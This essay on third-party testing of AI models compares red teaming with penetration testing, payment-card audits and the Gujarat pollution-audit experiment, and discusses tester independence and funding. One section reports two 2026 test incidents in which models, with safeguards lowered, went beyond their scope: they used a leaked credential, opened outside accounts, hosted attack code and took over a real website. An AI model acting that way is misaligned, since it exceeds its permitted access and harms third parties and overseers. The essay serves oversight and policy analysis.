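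METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

These replies deal with money and timing better than with friendship or career prospects. But the two complaints also imply opposite biases. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous might exaggerate a bad result, while someone with friends at OpenAI might play it down. Readers can't tell from affiliation alone which way a particular report is biased, or whether it is biased at all. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low but sharply criticised the evidence, which doesn't fit either bias very well.

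The proposed alternatives have their own interests. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Each reviewer would then have a motive to find fault and a chance to learn its rival's secrets. Some people considered such reviews unlikely because the competition is fierce.

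Evaluators' dependence on companies for access may matter more than their social ties. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A legal right to test would ease that pressure on every evaluator, whatever its members believe. Disclosing test methods would also help, because a second team with different loyalties could then repeat the test.

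### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners object to outside testing altogether. They argue that developers should have to show that a dangerous technology is safe before they build it, whereas a testing regime lets them continue until an outsider proves danger. On this view, evaluators help developers by taking on the burden of proof with limited time and access, and the public may be reassured when they find no serious problem. Campaigners add that the effort would be better spent on winning laws that restrict development, because without them developers need not stop after a bad result.

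Defenders of testing reply that evaluators didn't decide who bears the burden of proof. In most legal systems people may sell a new product until legislators restrict it, so somebody has to persuade the legislators, and test results can help. A stricter law would also need people who know how to test models. A partial precedent is the American law that has required makers of new drugs to prove them effective as well as safe since 1962. That requirement built on decades of weaker regulation and followed a public outcry.

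The reply is right about where the burden came from, but companies may still present a clean test as proof of safety. The European code shifts part of the burden by requiring developers to justify in writing, before releasing a model, why its risks are acceptable. But it lets those developers decide whether their own justification is good enough. A law modeled on drug approval would give that decision to a regulator.

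A law requiring developers to show that a model is safe couldn't rely on a clean red-teaming report alone, because even thousands of failed attacks don't prove safety. Legislators would have to specify what other evidence a developer needs, such as proof that its monitoring catches the attacks that get through, and how much remaining risk they are willing to accept.

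## Penetration testing and payment-card security assessments

Companies were paying outsiders to break into their computer systems long before anyone sold red teaming for language models. Penetration testers usually keep their reports secret too, and the client usually chooses and pays them. Secrecy does less harm in penetration testing, partly because testers have established ways of recording their work and partly because an ordinary computer system is easier to retest than a model.

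### How a penetration test is bought and run

If the bank from the earlier example also wants its online banking site tested, it can use existing rules. The University of South Carolina, for instance, tells its testers to follow the payment-card industry's guidance and a manual from the US standards agency NIST. The testers must also describe their qualifications and explain how they stay independent. The NIST manual, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), gives advice on organising a test that is less dated than its list of tools.

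Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, which continues throughout the test. During planning, the bank and the tester sign written rules of engagement. These list which systems the tester may and may not attack, the permitted methods and hours, how to handle any data found, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Without this permission, the same actions would usually be a crime. If another company hosts part of the site, it usually has to consent in writing too. The tester should also check that every public address on the list belongs to the bank.

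The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, adds that both sides should agree on what counts as success, so that the tester knows when to stop. It discourages tests in which the client tells the tester nothing, because the tester then spends paid hours finding out what the client already knew. It also advises clients to keep their protective filters from interfering, since the aim is to test the systems behind them. CSET's suggestion of attacking a model without its safeguards rests on similar reasoning.

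During the attack, testers try to exploit the weaknesses they have found, and log each action with the time, target, tool and command. The log lets the bank tell its tester from a real intruder, and protects the tester if the bank blames it for a crash. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that staff sometimes tighten security settings before an announced test and loosen them afterwards. An AI developer could do the same by giving testers a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells.

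The report lists each flaw, the systems it affects, its severity and how to fix it. After the bank fixes the flaws, the tester tries to exploit them again and writes a second, shorter report with the original findings and the retest results.

### Two AI tests that left their boundaries

Two outside tests of OpenAI's models went wrong in July 2026 over issues that good rules of engagement cover. In both, the testers lowered the model's safeguards and had it attack simulated targets to measure how well it could hack.

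According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the models could use the open internet. The institute found 19 events outside the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside companies and put attack code on a publicly accessible server. OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

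The test began on 25 July. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, six days later. They may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but a notification deadline is easy to write into a contract.

Irregular made a different mistake. It told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, which gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and operated it using credentials it found. By early August, Irregular had paused the tests and notified the outsiders affected. It had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

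Confirming who owns each address, as Scarfone and colleagues advise, would probably have caught the matching name if Irregular had done it for fictional targets as well as real ones. The British case is harder, because the people running the test had a clear boundary in mind but did not communicate it. Scarfone and colleagues want every tester to read and understand the plan. A human professional would probably also know, without being told, not to use a stranger's credential. An AI agent may not infer this, so its instructions have to state such limits explicitly, and the network should block whatever the instructions forbid.

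OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers, approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and sets rules for credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting an incident. Penetration testers would already have been familiar with most of these procedures in 2008.

### Why a secret report does less harm

A client can check a penetration tester's findings itself. If a report to a bank explains how any logged-in customer can open another customer's statements, the bank's programmers can follow the steps to confirm the flaw, then repeat them after the repair to check that it is fixed. By confirming the flaw, they reproduce the result in the ACM's terms, and they don't need anyone's permission to do so.

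Flaws in shared software can also be made public while the report stays private. If the tester finds a weakness in a program that thousands of other companies use, the program's supplier can fix it and announce it under a standard identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of known flaws. Every other user can then check whether it runs the affected version, without learning that the bank had a problem.

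Testers can describe how serious a flaw is on a common scale too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The first four factors cover the attacker's route in, the difficulty of the attack, the access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a victim has to do something. *C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The standard assigns a number to each option for each factor. For the flaw in the bank's statements, which an attacker can use over the internet with an ordinary login, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84. The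 impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, because the flaw exposes data without changing or blocking it. Their sum rounds up to 6.5, which is a "medium" score in CVSS.

A flaw that lets every bank customer see every other customer's statements can get a medium severity score, though the bank would probably consider it more serious. The score leaves out how much the data matters to the particular business, and testers often adjust it. The PCI Security Standards Council asks testers to explain their reasoning when they adjust a score, or when a flaw is so specific to one client that no standard score exists. But two testers who agree on the facts will get the same basic score, and a reader who disagrees with it can see which factor to dispute.

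None of this helps the bank's customers much, because they don't see the report and a flaw in the bank's own code normally gets no CVE number. A report with no findings is no easier to interpret than a clean AI red-teaming report, since replaying an attack can only confirm flaws that somebody found.

### Who checks the payment-card checkers

The payment-card industry has built a system around such tests. Its Data Security Standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The card companies impose it through contracts, so it isn't a law. They require an outside assessment of businesses that handle more than a million card transactions a year, according to the FTC (2016).

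In payment-card security assessments, the assessor and the penetration tester have separate roles. The tester carries out the attack, and the assessor checks the business against the entire standard, including whether it has had a proper penetration test.

Assessors need approval from the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard. The council's *QSA Qualification Requirements v4.0* requires an assessment firm to carry insurance, show relevant experience and have a policy on conflicts of interest. Its staff must declare possible conflicts in writing when they join and every year afterwards. The firm can't assess a company that it controls or that controls it. Individual assessors must also pass the council's training course, according to its *Become a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA)*.

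The PCI Security Standards Council audits assessors' work and can revoke their approval. Before doing so, it can put a firm into "remediation", for example because a series of the firm's reports lacked documentation or its insurance lapsed. The council's *QSA Remediation Statement* nonetheless expresses "full confidence" in every assessor on its public list.

The rules for penetration testers are looser. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* reproduces the current requirement, which calls for a test from inside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester doesn't have to be an approved assessor. The rules even accept first-party testing by an employee, as long as the employee doesn't report to the managers of the tested systems.

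The business must have a documented method and keep the test results and records of its repairs for at least 12 months, according to a copy of the rules from Cloudaware, a cloud-management company. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* gives the aim as finding exploitable weaknesses and correcting them.

The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance suggests but doesn't require an outline for penetration test reports. It also includes a checklist for readers of these reports, covering the testers' credentials, evidence of their independence, any limits on their time or methods, and which findings need a retest. The checklist doesn't cover fees, but a reader using it would notice several of the omissions that Staufer and colleagues found in reports on AI systems.

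The business being assessed hires and pays the assessor, so the assessor is strictly a second party. The process differs from most AI red teaming mainly in who reads the result. The assessor fills in a compulsory template, and the report goes to the card companies, the merchant's acquirer (the bank that processes its card payments), or both. If thieves steal card numbers from a merchant, other banks have to cancel and replace the cards, so the card companies have good reason to want an honest report, and they can put pressure on a merchant that fails. In AI, the EU's AI Office has a comparable right to see the evidence, but only for the most powerful models, and nobody in a similar position receives the report on the bank's chatbot.

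### What happened when people questioned the assessors

In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessment firms, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon's security business, to explain how they conducted assessments. The FTC issued the orders under its power to demand information for studies, so they did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

The FTC asked how firms bid for work and staffed it, according to the Data Protection Report (2016). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) noted that the agency also asked whether clients could influence the scope of an assessment or the drafting of the report, and demanded contracts, notes and test results from sample jobs. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, reported that the FTC requested each firm's revenue from assessments and the percentage of clients that passed.

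A pass rate near 100% would look suspicious, but an assessor may have pointed out problems and waited for the client to fix them before writing the final report. Drafts would help distinguish the two cases, which is presumably why the FTC asked about them. The same questions would be worth asking AI red-teaming vendors. The FTC doesn't appear to have published results from the study, so outsiders can't tell how common the conflicts were.

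The public has learned little more from lawsuits. Thieves took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, two months after the security firm Trustwave told the company that it complied with the card standards, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. Two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both Target and Trustwave in March 2014, seeking at least $5 million for the cost of cancelling and replacing cards. Trustwave's chief executive denied that the firm had anything to do with the breach or had provided data security services to Target, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*. Both banks dropped their suits within days without giving a reason, so the court never decided whether an assessor that approves a company owes anything to the banks that relied on the approval.

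A suit by the casino operator Affinity Gaming got further, but it concerned a different service. Affinity had hired Trustwave to investigate and contain a breach in 2013, and alleged that Trustwave had missed the true source and falsely assured it that the problem was over, according to SecurityWeek. In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let the claims for breach of contract and fraud go ahead and dismissed some of the negligence claims, as Trader (2016) reported in *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*. The ruling did not decide whether the remaining claims were true. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* lists no later coverage, so the final outcome is unclear.

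The two cases are weak evidence that a client with a contract has a better chance in a lawsuit against a security firm than an outsider who relied on the firm's work. If the same is true for AI, the bank could perhaps sue a vendor that lied about its test, but a customer whose data leaked would find it much harder to sue.

Delve, a start-up, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, two common attestations in which an auditor vouches for a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company had faked evidence and written auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks. According to Inc., Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates. Several clients have said they are moving to rivals.

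These are still allegations, so the case can't show how often attestations are false. It does show that readers of an attestation depend on the auditor's independence. A SOC 2 report rests on evidence that the auditor examined. If the company preparing that evidence also wrote the auditor's conclusion, nobody independent would have checked anything, though the paperwork could look normal. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* by Chio (2026) describes this as a gap between the document and a supplier's actual practices. Chio runs a company, Coverbase, but the point doesn't depend on that. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates.

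An AI vendor's certificate that a chatbot "passed red teaming" would have the same weakness.

### Accredited testers and supervised tests

CREST, a nonprofit membership body founded in Britain, tries to help buyers judge testers before hiring them. It accredits firms after reviewing areas including their procedures and how they protect clients' data, and it sets exams for individual testers. The PCI Security Standards Council mentions CREST's certificates as one possible sign of competence, but it doesn't endorse them and advises buyers to ask about experience too. Such checks could ease the problem Akerlof described, because a careless firm should find it harder to pass an exam than to persuade a buyer.

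Accreditation has not made the trade much more open. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for DSIT, the British technology department, used CREST's membership to contact 252 firms around the world, and two offered to be interviewed. The short schedule, about three months for the whole project, probably contributed to the low response.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, goes further by requiring selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Testers study the attackers most likely to target an institution and imitate their methods on its live systems.

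Financial authorities decide which institutions must take part. The institution proposes which of its important functions to test, but the authority must approve the scope, so a bank can't exclude its weakest system on its own. DORA's requirements for testers include expertise, insurance, and either accreditation or adherence to a formal code of conduct. Some institutions may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but they must use external testers for every third test. The largest banks must always use external testers.

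Afterwards, the institution gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements, and authorities in other EU countries can accept that confirmation. The institution still pays for the test, and the public still sees none of the results. But the institution no longer controls the scope alone, which makes a flattering test harder to arrange. The European code of practice for AI has no step in which an authority approves the scope of each outside test.

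### How far the comparison goes

AI red teaming could borrow much of this, including written rules, detailed logs, checklists for readers and supervised scoping. It would still lack some of what makes penetration testing easy to check.

| | Penetration testing | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Listed systems, most of which the client can repair | A model that often belongs to another company, and the product around it |
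| Stability of a finding | The same steps usually give the same result | The same prompt may work only some of the time |
| Proof of a fix | The steps no longer work | The success rate falls over many attempts, including new attacks |
| Tester's qualification | Established exams and accreditation | No widely accepted equivalent |
| Liability | Contract terms, plus compulsory insurance for card assessors | Mostly contract terms |
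| Disclosure | Secret report, but public identifiers for flaws in shared software | Secret report, and rarely a public identifier |

The difference matters most in the retest. A penetration tester can often confirm a fix in one attempt, but an AI red-teaming vendor may need many. Suppose one of the vendor's prompts made a bank's chatbot leak data in 20% of attempts. The bank changes something, and the vendor tries the prompt five more times without success. Even if the change did nothing, all five attempts would fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The vendor needs 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the prompt now works less than 1% of the time.

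Even if a prompt fails 300 times, the result covers only that prompt. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that when one part of an application has a flaw, other parts often have similar ones, but programmers can search their code for the same mistake. Developers can't search a model's weights for every wording that would produce a leak, so they reduce the attack's success rate more often than they remove the flaw.

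Severity is also harder to agree on. CVSS measures damage to a computer system and its data, so it doesn't readily apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm or gives half of a dangerous recipe. It also has no factor for an attack that works one time in 20. Vendors can write their own scales, as Scale AI has, but one firm may rate a finding "critical" and another may rate the same finding "medium".

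Public identifiers for security flaws suit AI products better than models. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email. Microsoft could fix that flaw centrally. When a model has a general tendency to obey a certain style of request, there is no faulty version to replace, and the same tendency may appear in several companies' models at once.

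The comparison therefore works best for the software around a model. If a bank's chatbot can open every account, the bank can restrict its permissions to the records of the logged-in customer. A penetration tester can check the new limit with ordinary methods, and it will hold whatever the prompt says. This fix doesn't work when the model's own text is harmful, as with dangerous medical advice, because there is no permission to restrict.

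## The Gujarat pollution audits and who should pay the tester

AI developers usually choose and pay the outside firms that test their models. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half the factories. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements so the researchers could estimate how often auditors had reported false readings.

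### The ordinary system and the reforms

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and it could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

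Judging by the prices, some auditors appear to have skipped the work. Factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. A careful auditor could hardly compete at that price, much like the careful vendors in Akerlof's market.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system and left 240 in the ordinary one. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.

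In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, they calculated

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings,

and then averaged the results across water and air pollutants. A score of 0 meant that the readings matched, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

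### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of factories in the ordinary system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes and a much lower one could look suspicious.

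Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reforms cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings in the reformed group still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the reformed system. The reforms therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

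About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group than in the ordinary system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the ordinary system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

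The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. Few developers face a comparable penalty after a bad red-teaming result, so more honest testing might improve their system cards without making their models any safer.

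### Which conclusions the experiment supports

The researchers chose the factories at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that the reforms together made reports more accurate. It can't show how much each reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories chose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with some checking. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have little reason to take them.

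Weaker evidence supports two of the reforms individually. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories in the ordinary system. But the Gujarat results don't prove that pooled funding alone would fix AI testing.

Auditors in both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters properly that day, which might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and those the colleges took unannounced. It doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why the gap was much smaller in the reformed group.

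The colleges might also have started colluding with auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

The lesson applies better to system cards than to the bank's private test of its chatbot. A factory paid for a report that the regulator was supposed to rely on, much as a developer pays for a result that it will show the public. The bank mainly needs the result for its own use, so it has less reason to want a false answer.

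### Why the second team needed to know the method

The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the factory, using the same standard procedures, so any difference between two readings had to come from ordinary variation, a change at the factory or a bad report. If the auditors had kept their methods secret, one accused of lying could have replied that the colleges had measured something else. An AI vendor that hides its prompts and judge can give the same reply to anyone who gets a different attack success rate.

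The researchers kept secret only which readings they would repeat. Auditors knew the chance of a check but not when one would happen. An AI vendor could likewise share its materials in confidence with a second team, without knowing which of its tests the team would rerun.

The public could get less information than the second team. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends explaining a test's purpose and the context its results apply to. Britain's AI Security Institute summarises it as arguing for openness while letting testers withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details.

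Suppose the bank's vendor had reported a success rate of 5% instead of 15%. A second team reruns 40 of the 200 prompts, chosen at random, and six succeed. If the true rate were 5%, six or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the vendor would need to explain the difference. A smaller understatement would be harder to detect. If the true rate were 10%, the team would expect four successes, but a true rate of 5% would also produce four or more in over 10% of such reruns. To detect it, the team would have to combine reruns from many of the vendor's jobs, as the researchers in Gujarat combined each auditor's readings.

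### Pooled funding, assigned testers and reruns

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those developers, would provide the initial funding. A tester paid this way would depend less on any one developer but would still depend on developers as a group. A compulsory levy seems safer, because developers couldn't cut their contributions after a year of embarrassing results.

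*Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators and business customers as other possible payers. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The proposal doesn't recommend a particular payment model, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Changing who pays would not be enough if the developer still chose the tester. METR, for example, gets its money from donations but relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

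The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. If that body also assigned testers, a developer would have to accept whichever qualified group the body chose.

Reruns have some industry support. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a developer's evaluations as one use of outside assessments. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST runs its own tests instead of checking a vendor's. But a similar facility could hold a vendor's secret questions for a second team to use.

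### Obstacles

The shortage of qualified testers may be the most immediate problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Demand could grow quickly, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If only two groups can test for a particular danger, assigning one at random provides little protection, because the developer can stay on good terms with both.

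Better pay could help attract more auditors. The Gujarat scheme attracted more than it needed, partly because it paid well. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests training academics and letting a lead auditor hire specialists, though neither would produce many experienced testers by next year.

Assigning a new tester every year would waste much of what the previous one had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client. GovAI notes that rotating evaluators can keep them from becoming too close to the company. A fixed, non-renewable term of several years would be a reasonable compromise.

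Developers would also have to share secrets with testers they hadn't chosen, some of whom might work with rivals. GovAI suggests company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on copying, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. Sealed computing could protect both sides. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

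Cost is a smaller obstacle for leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a full repeat cost as much as the original, repeating one audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. This would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a start-up, so a levy should probably rise with revenue.

The lack of an agreed measure is harder to overcome. A milligram per cubic metre means the same thing to every auditor, and in Gujarat the law set the pollution limit. An attack success rate has no fixed meaning, and it can change from one run to the next.

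Variation alone wouldn't prevent useful checks, because factory emissions also vary from day to day. Nor does a rerun require the field to agree on a measure, since the second team can use the first team's definition of success even if it contains mistakes.

Paying testers for accuracy would be riskier in AI than it was in Gujarat. A vendor paid only for results that a second team could reproduce would favour familiar attacks that work every time over a new one that works once in 20 attempts. The fund could avoid this by paying separately for new failures that the second team confirms.

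### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs the nonprofit AVERI, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. His many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| | Time and access | What it could miss | Independence |
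|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Differences between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and reruns of some company tests | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue and published terms |
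| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

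The first two levels let the developer pay, so these "third-party" audits could, strictly speaking, be second-party tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors shouldn't depend heavily on one client, but notes that the limits used in other fields, 10% or 15% of an auditor's revenue from a single client, might be too strict when there are so few leading developers.

The proposal also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. This body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. That would be closer to the Gujarat checks than the reruns at AAL-2 are, because those reruns test the developer's work rather than the auditor's.

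Some existing tests reach AAL-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) also compares the first level to the outside testing that developers already use. OpenAI's pilots with embedded assessors have some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews. No leading developer appears to have publicly committed to a particular level.

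### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of testers that Transluce founded and chairs. Its other founding members include METR, AVERI, RAND and SecureBio. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and gives them freedom over their methods. Reports should also identify the evaluator and describe the scope of the test and any limits on access or publication.

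In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with stricter terms for testers inside companies. It says that these testers should not have "other significant commercial business" with leading developers, which would probably exclude Gray Swan, given its paid work for them. The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. More than 200 people had signed it when Transluce's *Governance* page was last updated.

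Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says the standard can't stop evaluators from softening a report to secure future access. His description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes too far, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report while still depending on Anthropic for access. But he is right that evaluators have an incentive to soften reports, and disclosure can't remove it. Assigning auditors to factories in Gujarat largely removed that incentive, because a factory couldn't reject next year's auditor.

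Outsiders also struggle to check whether a test meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 in a study of twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were secret, so it relied on outward signs of access and independence.

The table compares the two proposals with the Gujarat reforms. A dash means that the reform isn't among the proposal's main terms.

| Gujarat reform | *Frontier AI Auditing* | AI Evaluator Forum |
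|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned at random | Independent selection at AAL-4, but not necessarily at random | — |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Someone other than the developer pays from AAL-3 | No payment that depends on findings |
| Second team repeats a sample | Possible through the proposed oversight body | Several evaluators, but no required reruns |
| Pay for accuracy | — | — |

The forum's members have endorsed AEF-1 by publishing it, but no leading developer appears to have made it a condition of all its outside tests. OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo follow parts of AEF-1, such as letting the tester describe the limits on its access, but OpenAI chose both testers.
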